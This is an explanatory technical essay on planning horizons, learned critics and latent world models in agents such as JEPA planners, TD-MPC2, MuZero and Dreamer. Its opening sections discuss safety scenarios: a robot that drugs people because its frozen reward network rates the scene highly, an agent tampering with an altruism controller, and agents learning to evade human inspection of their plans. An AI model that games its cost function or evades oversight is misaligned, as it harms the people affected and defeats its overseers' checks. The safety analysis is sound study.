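LeCun also lists social drives, such as taking pleasure in human joy, but does not explain how to compute them. Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers could train a network on these ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. In Byrnes's example of what might go wrong, the agent straps people to beds and gives them a permanent supply of heroin. The people are delirious and praise the robot, so the network rates the scene highly.

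A planner makes such errors much more dangerous because it searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose the cost module is right about 9,999 of 10,000 candidate plans but rates one disastrous plan as the best. A planner that compares all 10,000 will choose the disaster every time, while an agent that picked at random would choose it about once in 10,000 tries. A better search method finds more of these errors. Byrnes points out that the frozen network may misjudge an unfamiliar situation, and the critic may misjudge where an unfamiliar plan will lead.

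One reader replied that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take the world model's latent states as input, not raw video, and LeCun's paper supports this reading. Byrnes answered that this might ease the first problem but would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge latent states that they can't read. The encoding also changes as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost must stay fixed, so a guardrail that reads "distance to the nearest person" from one part of the latent state could stop working after an update.

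The latent state may also lack the information that a guardrail needs. Maes and colleagues tested how much about a scene they could recover from the latent states of LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM, and they could not reliably recover a cube's orientation from any of the three. A guardrail against tipping over a full cup would need the cup's orientation.

Byrnes offers an argument and hypothetical cases, not experiments, and accepts that a solution probably exists, because people have social drives and are often kind. But those drives might depend on growing up in a human body among other humans, and engineers could hardly reproduce that upbringing. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to solve this problem before they develop the rest of the architecture.

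### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, thinks a modified version of the architecture might be made safe. One of his proposals is an "altruism controller", a separate module that tracks how much each kind of drive contributes to the agent's plans. Concern for people's wellbeing should normally contribute more to a day's plan than concern for the agent's own resources. If the balance looked unusual, the controller would make the agent stop and plan again. Leventov admits that this module could also fail and that the agent might tamper with it.

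Leventov also suggests adding critics that judge plans by the standards of ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes replied that he had no idea how to turn this into code, even if it only had to satisfy one person's view of those disciplines. They did not resolve how to do it, and Leventov concedes that the approach would need an enormous amount of new science.

A third suggestion addresses the shifting latent states more directly. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Leventov describes immutability as a matter of degree. Developers could freeze the higher levels of the world model between releases, or update them so slowly that the cost terms and the people supervising the agent can keep up. Leventov considers five years a realistic minimum for people to adjust to a new kind of mind. This would keep a guardrail's inputs stable, but the agent would learn new abstract ideas very slowly,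 and competitors would have a reason to update faster.

### Reading the plan before it runs

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that the architecture's main advantage is that the agent plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. His case does not depend on a perfect cost function. If people can decode the predicted states, they can see what the agent intends to do and block any plan that includes a catastrophe. Even when the states are hard to decode, each action has a clear explanation that a policy network doesn't provide: the agent chose it because its model predicted that it would lead to a low-cost state.

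Vendrov expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn to anticipate and evade such checks, but thinks the defenders would still have a large advantage. Most safety problems would come from interactions between the modules, so developers would have to rely on extensive testing, as makers of self-driving cars do. Much would also depend on the people who deploy the agent, including how much power they give it and how long they let it plan.

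Byrnes, commenting on Vendrov's post, was less hopeful and called interpretability extraordinarily hard in this design, though even harder in others. Another commenter doubted that dividing a network into labelled parts makes its contents easier to read. Vendrov worries mainly that if developers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might start making its own decisions, and the predicted states would no longer explain the agent's behaviour.

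LeCun's design also leaves two gaps in plan-checking. In Mode-1 the agent acts without a rollout, so there is no plan to inspect. In Mode-2 an inspector can read the T predicted states, but the only information about what follows is the critic's estimate, a single number that may reflect a harmless future or a terrible one. With V-JEPA 2-AC's planner settings, the inspector would see the next 13 centimetres of movement.

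## How far ahead a planner should look

V-JEPA 2-AC plans one movement ahead and LeWorldModel plans 25 actions ahead, although many useful tasks take far longer. A longer rollout lets a planner account for later consequences, such as the cost of 10 at step 4 of route A. But longer rollouts also make the search harder, let more prediction error build up, and add more possible plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

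### Why longer plans can turn out worse

If each action has ten options, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, of which a planner can try perhaps a few hundred. Longer plans also take more predictions to evaluate, so on a fixed computing budget, a planner that looks four times as far ahead can compare only a quarter as many plans. When Alrasheed and colleagues had a planner look further ahead but compare fewer plans on eight simulated robot tasks, the average success rate rose, but success at opening a drawer fell from 100% to 75%.

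Prediction errors accumulate because the model's output at one step is its input at the next. Suppose the model adds an error of size d at every step and multiplies any existing error by a factor a. After H steps the total error is at most

d × (1 + a + a² + … + aᴴ⁻¹)

If a is 0.8, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 5d. If a is 1, the total reaches 20d after twenty steps. If a is 1.2, the total is about 7d after five steps but 187d after twenty. A model that is accurate enough for a short plan can therefore be useless for a long one.

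The planner's search makes errors in the world model more dangerous, as it does errors in the cost module. Suppose a household robot's world model learned from recordings in which the robot always used doors. The recordings contain no examples of a robot driving into a wall, so the model might predict that the robot comes out on the other side. A planner looking for the shortest way into the next room will then choose to drive through the wall. The robot hits the wall, observes that it has not moved, and plans again, but the model still predicts that the next attempt will succeed. Longer plans can reach more of these unfamiliar situations.

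*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an error a "hole" and proves that the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best available plan by at most twice the largest error in any plan's predicted cost. If the best plan's true cost is 10 and no prediction is off by more than 3, the model predicts a cost of at most 13 for that plan. The planner picks a different plan only if its predicted cost is no higher, so the true cost of the chosen plan is at most 16.

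This guarantee depends on the worst error among all the plans the planner considers. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data, which can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong about unrecorded actions. In tests by You and colleagues, three models trained to push a T-shaped block had similar prediction errors on held-out recordings, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs on two tasks, success had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with this error, compared with 0.62 for a measure of accuracy on the states that the planner's own plans reached. The researchers trained only three models per setting, so these figures are rough.

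Developers can fill gaps in the world model by recording the results of unusual actions, or they can penalize plans that lead to unfamiliar states. The penalty would keep the household robot away from the wall, but it would also discourage good plans that the robot has never tried.

### Short horizons as protection against overfitting

With limited data, an agent can earn more reward in the long run by giving future rewards less weight when it plans. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates how its environment works from a fixed set of observations, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. Its designers judge it by long-run reward, using a discount factor γ* such as 0.99, but the agent may plan with a lower discount factor γ. Lowering γ resembles shortening the rollout, because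 rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away (10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99) count for little.

Compared with the best possible policy, the agent's loss of long-run reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(γ* − γ)R / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2NK/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward available in one step, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and N is the number of state-action pairs. K is the number of policies that could be optimal, at discount factor γ, in some environment with the same rewards. The term before the plus sign accounts for the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero when γ equals γ*. The term after it accounts for the loss from errors in the estimated model, which shrinks with more data but grows steeply with γ.

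For example, let R be 1 and γ* be 0.99, so that the agent can lose at most 100. Suppose that the square root equals 0.01, and that collecting a hundred times as much data lowers it to 0.001. If K stays the same, for simplicity, the limits on the loss are:

| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 88 | 200 |
| A hundred times as much data | 81 | 20 |

With little data, the limit on the loss for γ = 0.99 guarantees nothing, since the loss cannot exceed 100 anyway, but the longer horizon has a much better guarantee once there is more data.

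In reality K grows with γ, which makes the problem similar to overfitting. At γ = 0 the agent compares only immediate rewards, which it already knows, so errors in its model of the environment cannot mislead it. As γ rises, more policies can look optimal, and the agent may choose one that fits the noise in a small sample, just as a very flexible curve fits the noise in a few data points.

Simulations by Jiang and colleagues support the claim that the shorter horizon does better, which a limit on the loss does not prove. In small, randomly generated environments, agents with little data earned more long-run reward when they planned with a γ well below γ*. The best γ rose as the data increased.

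Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the question to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. For example, a robot may be unable to tell a locked door from an unlocked one, so its data mix two situations that need different plans. The paper's analysis supports the idea that a shorter planning horizon can help, especially for such agents.

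In both studies, the designers still want long-run reward. The agent looks less far ahead because that gets more of it.

### Targets beyond the end of the rollout

Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far away a target can be before a robot's planner starts to fail. They trained a small predictor for each of five pretrained image and video encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1. They tested the resulting world models mainly on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a door or pressing a button.

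At several points in an expert's demonstration, the model predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. Each plan's score was the smallest distance between any of its predicted states and a later frame of the demonstration, so lower scores were better. The researchers counted the ranking as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random plans scored lower than the expert's.

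The ranking was reliable for targets up to five steps away with three of the encoders and up to ten steps away with the other two. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. On recordings of a real robot arm, the reliable range was no longer than in simulation.

The researchers then tried to extend this range. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not rank plans reliably any further ahead. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range for V-JEPA 2.1 from five steps to ten, but training on twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further.

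Longer rollouts during planning helped. For targets twenty steps away, 33% of random plans beat the expert's plan with five-step rollouts, 16% with ten-step rollouts and none with twenty-step rollouts. In a drawer-closing task, about three quarters of the random plans beat the expert's with five-step rollouts.

Short rollouts can miss necessary detours, as with the U-shaped wall. They also work badly when the target is far away, because all plans end at a similar distance from it. On one task, the best random plan scored 40% better than the average one when the target was five steps away, but only 3% better when it was twenty steps away.

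Even with the simulator's perfect predictions, as described earlier, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model it fell from 76% to 40%. Perfect prediction was therefore worth 16 percentage points when the target was within reach of the rollout and about one point when it was not. (The comparison is approximate, because the simulator's planner measured distances between real positions and the learned model's planner used latent states.)

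The researchers also let the V-JEPA 2.1 planner control the arm in sixteen tasks, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. Except in the last row below, it received only a picture of the finished task:

| Rollout | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | None after the start | Finished task | 23% |
| 30 steps | None after the start | Finished task | 36% |
| 5 steps | After every step | Finished task | 30% |
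| 30 steps, same computation | After every step | Finished task | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | After every step | Finished task | 52% |
| 5 steps | After every step | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning from new observations added 7 points with short rollouts and 16 with long ones. Replanning corrects the planner's estimate of where the arm is, which is of limited use if the planner cannot identify which plan leads towards the goal. Longer rollouts helped even with the same total compute, which reduced the number of candidate plans per round from 100 to 17.

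Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's solution to the same episode, so the planner was in effect given the route. A robot in a new situation would need another source of subgoals, such as a coarser planner. The goal pictures also helped because they showed exactly where the objects would be at the end of the current episode. When the picture came from an episode with a different starting arrangement, thirty-step rollouts raised success only from 25% to 32%, and success fell on five of the sixteen tasks.

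The same world model also improved a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, a network that maps images and instructions directly to robot actions. Alrasheed and colleagues had π0, a VLA model, propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model predicted five steps of each, and the arm began the sequence predicted to come closest to a nearby subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77% across the sixteen tasks and did not fall on any of them. On variants of familiar tasks, it rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it stayed below 10% because the planner could only choose among π0's proposals, which were all bad.

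This combination avoids most of the search because the VLA model has already ruled out the millions of pointless movements. Five-step rollouts are then enough to choose the next action, provided that something supplies nearby targets, which in these tests was again an expert demonstration. On the seven tasks where π0 had room to improve, the learned world model achieved 82% of the perfect simulator's gain, so better prediction would have added little.

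All the control tests used one simulated arm, and most comparisons relied on a single trained model. No test used rollouts longer than thirty steps, so the results do not show where the benefit of looking further ahead would end.

### Finding the best length by trial

On tasks with a running reward instead of a goal picture, a planner can look too far ahead. *HaM-World* reports tests on four simulated control tasks, with an agent that normally plans six steps ahead. The researchers kept the trained models fixed and changed only H:

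| Task | Reward at H = 6 | Best H | Reward at best H | Reward at H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Run like a cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reach a point with an arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Planning twenty steps ahead took three to five times as long as planning six steps ahead, and it lowered the reward on three of the four tasks. The reward fell most on the finger task, where the model's prediction error after twenty steps was 16 times its error after three. TD-MPC2, a rival agent, began with a larger error on this task, but its error hardly grew, so its predictions were more accurate from ten steps onwards.

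The best H in this table partly reflects how the researchers trained the agent. It learned from sequences of eight steps and collected its data while planning six steps ahead, so at H = 20 the planner relied on predictions far longer than any in training. Longer training sequences might have changed the best H. The agent also adds a critic's estimate to the end of each rollout, so a six-step rollout still accounts for rewards after step six.

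*UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that success in goal-reaching tasks levelled off instead of falling as the planner looked further ahead. The planner succeeded 68.4% of the time with two-step rollouts, 75.8% with five steps and 76.0% with ten. Comparing 256 candidate plans instead of 64 added just 0.3 points and more than halved the planning speed. These results come from a single random seed, so such small differences may be chance. A designer choosing from them would still pick five steps, since ten halved the planning speed for almost no gain in success.

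### A better predictor that planned worse

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* shows how engineers can go wrong by picking the model with the smallest one-step error and then choosing H. The reproduction compared three versions of LeWorldModel on the task in which a dot moves between two rooms. Each plan covered 25 steps, and goals were either 25 steps (near) or 100 steps (far) away in a recorded episode. An error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

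| Version | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original release | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random movement | n/a | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate models planned better for near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin for far ones. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models finished further from the goal, on average, than a dot that moved at random. They tended to overshoot, so extra time hardly helped them, whereas it raised the least accurate model's success rate from 54% to 80%.

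An accurate model may make the differences between plans look sharper, so the planner commits to large movements. The cost function depends only on where a plan ends and doesn't penalize speed along the way. The paper does not test this explanation. The difference might instead come from the input, since the two accurate versions used the last three images and the other version used only one.

The far goals were also unusual because they came from recorded episodes that had run to the maximum length, and in nearly all of these the policy collecting the data had failed to reach its own target. With one trained model per version and 50 attempts per test, the results are not enough to establish that accuracy harms long-range planning in general. But an engineer who chose by one-step error would have picked a model that reached 26% of the far goals over one that reached 80%. Testing each candidate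 model at the distances it will be used for avoids this mistake.

### Shallow search in MuZero

Researchers had noticed several years earlier that deep search often adds little. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by searching through the predictions of a learned model. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) limited or removed parts of this search in environments including Atari games, simulated robots and a small version of Go. Shallow, simple searches did as well as more complex ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks.

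Planning was most useful during training, when it gave MuZero's policy better moves to imitate and more useful experience to learn from. MuZero also uses a critic to evaluate the states where its search stops, so even a shallow search can account for later moves.

### Why designers will lengthen rollouts

In all these experiments, researchers adjust the rollout length to improve success or speed up planning. HaM-World's planner could switch from six steps to twenty without retraining, and the six-step setting was not meant to keep the agent from pursuing distant aims.

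Better models will often make longer rollouts worthwhile. In the eight-task test by Alrasheed and colleagues, with targets twenty steps away, lengthening the rollouts from five steps to twenty raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the perfect simulator. The two planners measured distance differently, so prediction errors may account for only part of the gap. But the result fits the analysis by Jiang and colleagues, in which the best horizon grows as the agent's knowledge of its environment improves. Cheaper computing also favors longer rollouts, because a planner can look further ahead without comparing fewer plans.

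Some rollouts will still be short. Extending a rollout past the goal may gain little, and designers can use critics or subgoals where long rollouts are too slow or unreliable. The objective then extends beyond the rollout, as it does with LeCun's critic.

Suppose a developer argues that a robot is safe because it plans only five steps ahead. A year later, the developer has a model that predicts reliably for fifty steps, and raising the planning horizon H from 5 to 50 makes the robot more successful. This changes one line of code and leaves the cost function the same, but the safety argument no longer applies.

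## Learned critics and what lies beyond the end of the plan

A developer who wants a robot to account for distant outcomes does not have to raise H. The planner can keep its short rollouts and add a critic's estimate of the cost still to come after the last step. It then minimises

J = c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹c_H + γᴴV(s′)

where c₁ to c_H are the predicted costs of the H steps, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the last predicted state and V is the critic.

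On the two routes described earlier, an accurate critic adds 10 to route A's cost and 2 to route B's. With γ = 1, the totals are 10 and 5, so a three-step planner picks B, as a five-step planner does, even though the three-step planner's rollouts stop before the step that costs 10.

### How a critic learns about distant costs

One way to train a critic is to let the agent run to the end, add up the costs that followed each state and fit a network to the totals. This is slow when episodes are long and impossible when they never end. Many critics instead use *temporal-difference learning*, which needs only one step at a time. After a step from state s to state s′ at cost c, the rule is

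V(s) ← V(s) + α × [c + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target, c + γV(s′), adds the cost the agent just observed to γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

On route A, with γ = 1, α = 1 and a critic that starts at 0 everywhere, the first trip changes only the estimate for the state just before step 4, from 0 to 10. On the second trip, the estimate for the state before step 3 rises to 10 because that state leads to one with an estimate of 10. On the third trip, the same happens for the state before step 2. A three-step plan ends just before step 4, so the critic's estimate at the end of the plan reflects the danger after one trip. A one-step plan ends just before step 2, so this takes three trips.

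Each update covers one step, but repeated updates can carry the effect of a cost back over any number of steps. Cutting the training data into short clips therefore slows the critic's learning without shortening the objective. Developers can compensate with *multi-step targets*, which add up several observed costs before using the critic's estimate.

### How much of the score comes from the critic

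If an agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step, forever, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The steps after the end of an H-step rollout contribute γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …, which equals γᴴ/(1 − γ). The critic therefore estimates a fraction γᴴ of the total, which is 97% for γ = 0.99 and H = 3.

| Critic's share of the total | H = 3 | H = 15 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 73% | 21% | 0.5% |
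| γ = 0.99 | 97% | 86% | 61% |
| γ = 0.997 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

At γ = 0.99, the rollout would need 69 steps to account for half of the total. Real costs differ from step to step, so the rollout's share varies between plans, but a planner with a short rollout and a high discount factor gets most of its score from the critic.

This also makes the critic's errors important. In the example with γ = 0.99, the total is 100 and the critic supplies 97 of it. If the critic's estimate is 1% too low for one plan but correct for another, the first plan looks better by about 1, which is the cost of a whole step.

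### TD-MPC2: three-step plans

Three well-known agents combine a learned world model with a critic in different ways. All of them maximise reward instead of minimising cost.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is the closest to the planners described so far. It has five learned parts: an encoder, a predictor of the next latent state, a reward predictor, a critic and a policy that proposes actions. The critic is a *Q-function*, which takes a state and an action and estimates the total discounted reward that follows.

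Before each action, the planner samples 512 sequences of three actions. Most are random, but 24 come from the policy. The planner scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate at the end. It refines its plan with MPPI over about six rounds, using the 64 best sequences from each.

Hansen and colleagues kept H at 3 for all 104 of their simulated tasks, which range from walking to picking up objects. They adjusted the discount factor instead, with the formula

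γ = 1 − 5/T

where T is the number of decisions in an episode, and γ has to stay between 0.95 and 0.995. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter, is then a fifth of the episode. For episodes of 500 decisions, γ is 0.99, so the agent plans three steps ahead but gives substantial weight to rewards 100 steps away. Hansen and colleagues note that planning without the critic would find only a locally optimal course of action, which is unlikely to be best in the long run.

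H = 3 doesn't even correspond to a fixed length of physical time. In *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, Nhu, Son and Lin (2025) modified TD-MPC2 so that one step of the model could span anywhere from about 1 to 50 milliseconds. A three-step plan could therefore cover anywhere from about 3 to 150 milliseconds.

TD-MPC2 has several safeguards against an overly optimistic critic. It trains five Q-functions, picks two at random for each training target and uses the lower estimate. It also trains the critic on latent states predicted by the world model, not just on encoded observations, because the planner only applies the critic to predicted states. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) describes this training on predicted states as common to the whole TD-MPC family.

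The planner can still favour plans that end in states the critic overrates. To counter this, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) lowers a plan's score when several critics disagree about its final state. It also uses multi-step targets and trains the policy to imitate actions from the most successful episodes. The average reward rose from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task for a simulated humanoid, and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. However, results varied widely between training runs, and the reward fell on some other tasks, such as running, where it went from 852 to 658.

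A critic can also score the intermediate steps of a plan. In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026), the planner for an off-road vehicle applies the critic to every predicted waypoint, not just the last.

### MuZero: a search tree

MuZero builds a tree of possible futures instead of sampling plans of a fixed length. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a search made up of many *simulations*, each with three stages:

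1. Starting from the present state, the search follows the most promising actions until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. The learned model predicts this new state and the reward for getting there. A second network supplies a value v for the state and a probability for each possible next action.
3. The search passes the result back to every action on the path and updates that action's average score.

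If the new state lies two steps ahead, the result for the first action is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v, the same formula as for a two-step plan with a critic. Go has no rewards before the end of the game, so a move's score is the average of the critic's estimates for the positions the search reached through that move.

To choose an action in the first stage, the search picks the one with the highest value of approximately

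Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average score so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), P is the probability from the network, n counts how often the search has tried this action, and N counts all tries from the same state. The search tries actions with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks as n grows, and the search then depends mainly on Q. After the last simulation, MuZero favours the action that the search tried most often.

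The search used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation adds one state, so an Atari search could reach at most 50 steps ahead, and it usually reached far fewer because it spread its simulations over several actions. During training, the model had to predict only five steps ahead.

The objective reaches much further. In board games γ is 1 and the critic learns from the final result, so a win 200 moves away counts as much as a win on the next move. In Atari games γ is 0.997, so a reward 333 decisions away, or about 22 seconds of play, keeps more than a third of its weight. The training target there adds up ten observed rewards and uses the search's value estimate for what follows.

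### Dreamer: a critic that trains a policy

Dreamer agents act without a planner, and the critic shapes their policy only during training. DreamerV3, which uses fifteen-step imagined rollouts, is still a starting point for new agents, for example in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026).

The newest version, Dreamer 4, plays the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained it in three phases on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. They first trained the world model to predict the video, then trained the same network to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, they froze the network's core and trained the policy inside the world model, without any contact with the real game.

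In this last phase, the world model and the policy generate imagined rollouts, and a critic learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards, including those after the rollout ends. The training target for each state is the predicted reward plus a discounted mixture of the critic's estimate for the next state and the next state's own target, weighted by a setting called λ. At λ = 0, the target reduces to the one-step rule above. At λ = 1, it adds up all the discounted rewards in the rollout and uses the critic only at the end. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose an action if the result was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse.

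Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games and an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%. Hafner and colleagues built another agent from a pretrained vision-language model and trained it only to imitate human players. It obtained the pickaxe in 11% of games. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

The critic gives almost no weight to a reward 20 minutes away. Its discount factor is 0.997 and the game runs at 20 steps per second, so a reward 17 seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away keeps less than 10⁻³¹. The agent gets as far as it does partly because it starts by imitating people who were pursuing long-term goals. The researchers also gave it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks, such as gathering materials and crafting tools, with a separate reward for each.

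| Agent | How far it looks ahead when it acts | Discount factor | Steps until a reward keeps about 37% of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 3 steps | 0.95 to 0.995, depending on the task | 20 to 200 |
| MuZero, board games | Varies, 800 simulations | 1 | No limit |
| MuZero, Atari | Varies, 50 simulations | 0.997 | 333 |
| Dreamer 4 | No rollout | 0.997 | 333 |

In all three agents, the discount factor and the critic determine how far into the future the objective extends, and the rollout horizon has little effect on this.

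### Goal distance as a substitute for a critic

V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel have no critic. Instead, they use the latent distance to the goal picture to rank states by how much remains to be done. This distance can mislead the planner, as straight-line distance misled the delivery robot behind the U-shaped wall.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, found a severe case in the task where a dot moves between two rooms. They chose distant goals, half of them on the other side of the wall, and LeWorldModel's planner reached only 7.0% of the goals. A simple linear formula could recover the dot's position from the latent state almost perfectly. But the parts of the latent state that encode position contributed less than 1% of the squared distance to the goal, so the planner was mostly comparing irrelevant details.

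The researchers kept the world model and the search method and replaced the cost. They trained a small network to predict the number of steps between two states from the same recorded episode. Two points on either side of a wall may be close together, but a recorded path between them has to go through the doorway, so the predicted number of steps is large. With this cost, success rose to 96.7%, and for PLDM it rose from 32.7% to 84.0%. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, success fell to zero, so the improvement came from the information about time.

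Results depended heavily on how far apart the training pairs were. A network trained on pairs up to 50 steps apart scored 35.0%, while one also trained on pairs much farther apart scored 97.5%. The recordings also had to include enough trips through the doorway, and the method failed when the researchers turned the wall to an orientation absent from the training data. The benefit was less clear on the block-pushing task, where contact between objects matters.

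The new cost estimates how much longer it will take to reach the goal. It is effectively a critic, although it uses no rewards or temporal-difference learning, and it gives a short plan an objective that extends to the goal.

Latent distance can be unreliable even when the goal is within reach of the plan. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) examined one plan for pushing a T-shaped block. The search lowered the latent distance to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's plan, but its actions had drifted far from the expert's, and the largest was more than twice as big. A low latent distance is therefore not enough evidence that a plan will move the block to the intended position.

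The LEAP planner adds a second test. A decoder translates the last two predicted latent states into physical quantities, such as positions, which must also match the goal. A plan that exploits an error in one description of the goal is less likely to match the other. LEAP also starts from a trained network's proposal and improves it with gradients instead of random sampling. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, though this comparison does not separate the effect of the second test from that of the better search.

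LEAP plans 25 steps ahead without a value function, and its goals were also 25 steps away. Its success therefore shows that a planner can do without a critic when the goal is nearby. For the distant goals that Li and colleagues tested, a planner still needs some way to estimate the distance left after its plan ends.

A language model can supply that estimate too. WebDreamer, a planner for agents that operate websites, simulates a few steps for each candidate action and has a language model rate the result. In the version tested in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), a rollout scores 1 for success, 0.5 if it is "on the right track" and 0 otherwise. Nobody trained this rater on rewards from the task, but a score of 0.5 is still a prediction about what will happen after the rollout ends.

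### Putting the value into the latent space

Instead of adding a critic to a JEPA, researchers can train the encoder so that latent distance itself becomes one. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, charge the agent a cost of 1 for every step on which it has not reached the goal. They then train the encoder so that the distance D from a state s to a goal g approximately satisfies

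D(s, g) = 1 + γD(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state on a good path. This is the temporal-difference target again, with a cost of 1 per step. The recorded paths were random, so an ordinary average would measure how long it takes to stumble upon the goal. The training loss therefore gives much more weight to errors in one direction, which pulls D towards the shortest continuations in the data. Destrade and colleagues warn that this biases the estimate in environments with an element of chance, where a short path may just have been lucky.

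The best version used a *quasi-distance*, which can differ between the outward and the return journey. In the following tests, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall or find its way through an unfamiliar maze:

| Latent distance | Wall, small moves | Wall, larger moves | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard JEPA | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Trained as a value, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
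| Trained as a value, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The discount factor limits how well this works for distant goals. A goal n steps away should lie at a distance of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, that is 9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and 63 for one 100 steps away, but 99.3 for 500 steps and 99.8 for 600. Moving from 600 steps away to 500 therefore changes the distance by less than half a unit, and a small error in the network can hide that change. Destrade and colleagues suggest using several latent spaces, with the higher ones covering longer stretches of time.

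LeCun's 2022 proposal already included a critic, so this work adds a part that V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel left out. It also makes the critic harder to find, because an engineer who inspected the finished planner would see only a world model and a distance to the goal.

### What it takes to keep the objective short

A designer who wants the objective to end with the rollout has to leave out the critic and anything else that does the same job, such as the distance to a faraway goal, a learned estimate of travel time, or a language model's rating of the agent's progress. The objective is then a sum of costs for things that happen during the H steps.

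Heavy discounting weakens the influence of later outcomes but does not remove it. With γ = 0.5 and H = 3, the critic still accounts for 12.5% of the total discounted cost when the cost per step is constant, and a large enough cost beyond the rollout can decide the agent's choice. Restricting the critic's training data does not create a cut-off either. Li and colleagues trained a network on gaps of up to 50 steps, but it still produced estimates for states much further apart, and the planner used them.

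The alternative is to keep a critic but train it only on costs before a fixed deadline. The critic then needs the time as an input, because the same state has less cost ahead of it when the deadline is closer. For the last step before the deadline, the training target must be the cost c without the term γV(s′). In the example with the two routes, a critic with a deadline after step 3 would add 0 to both three-step plans, and the planner would choose route A again.

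The deadline also has to stay fixed. A critic that always predicts costs over the next ten steps would give a three-step planner a thirteen-step objective, and that window would move forward for as long as the agent ran. If a developer used an ordinary critic's estimate in the target for the last step, that target would include costs from after the deadline, and the one-step updates would carry them back to every earlier state.

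## Planning at several time scales

A critic reduces everything that happens after a short plan to one number. An agent can also account for the distant future by planning it in less detail. Meta AI illustrates this with a cook making crêpes. The cook mixes flour, milk and eggs, ladles batter into a pan, lets it fry and flips the crêpe. Ladling consists of scooping up batter and spreading it around the pan, and both actions are made up of hand movements that change from one millisecond to the next. It is easy to predict that there will be crêpes in ten minutes, even though nobody can predict where the cook's fingers will be.

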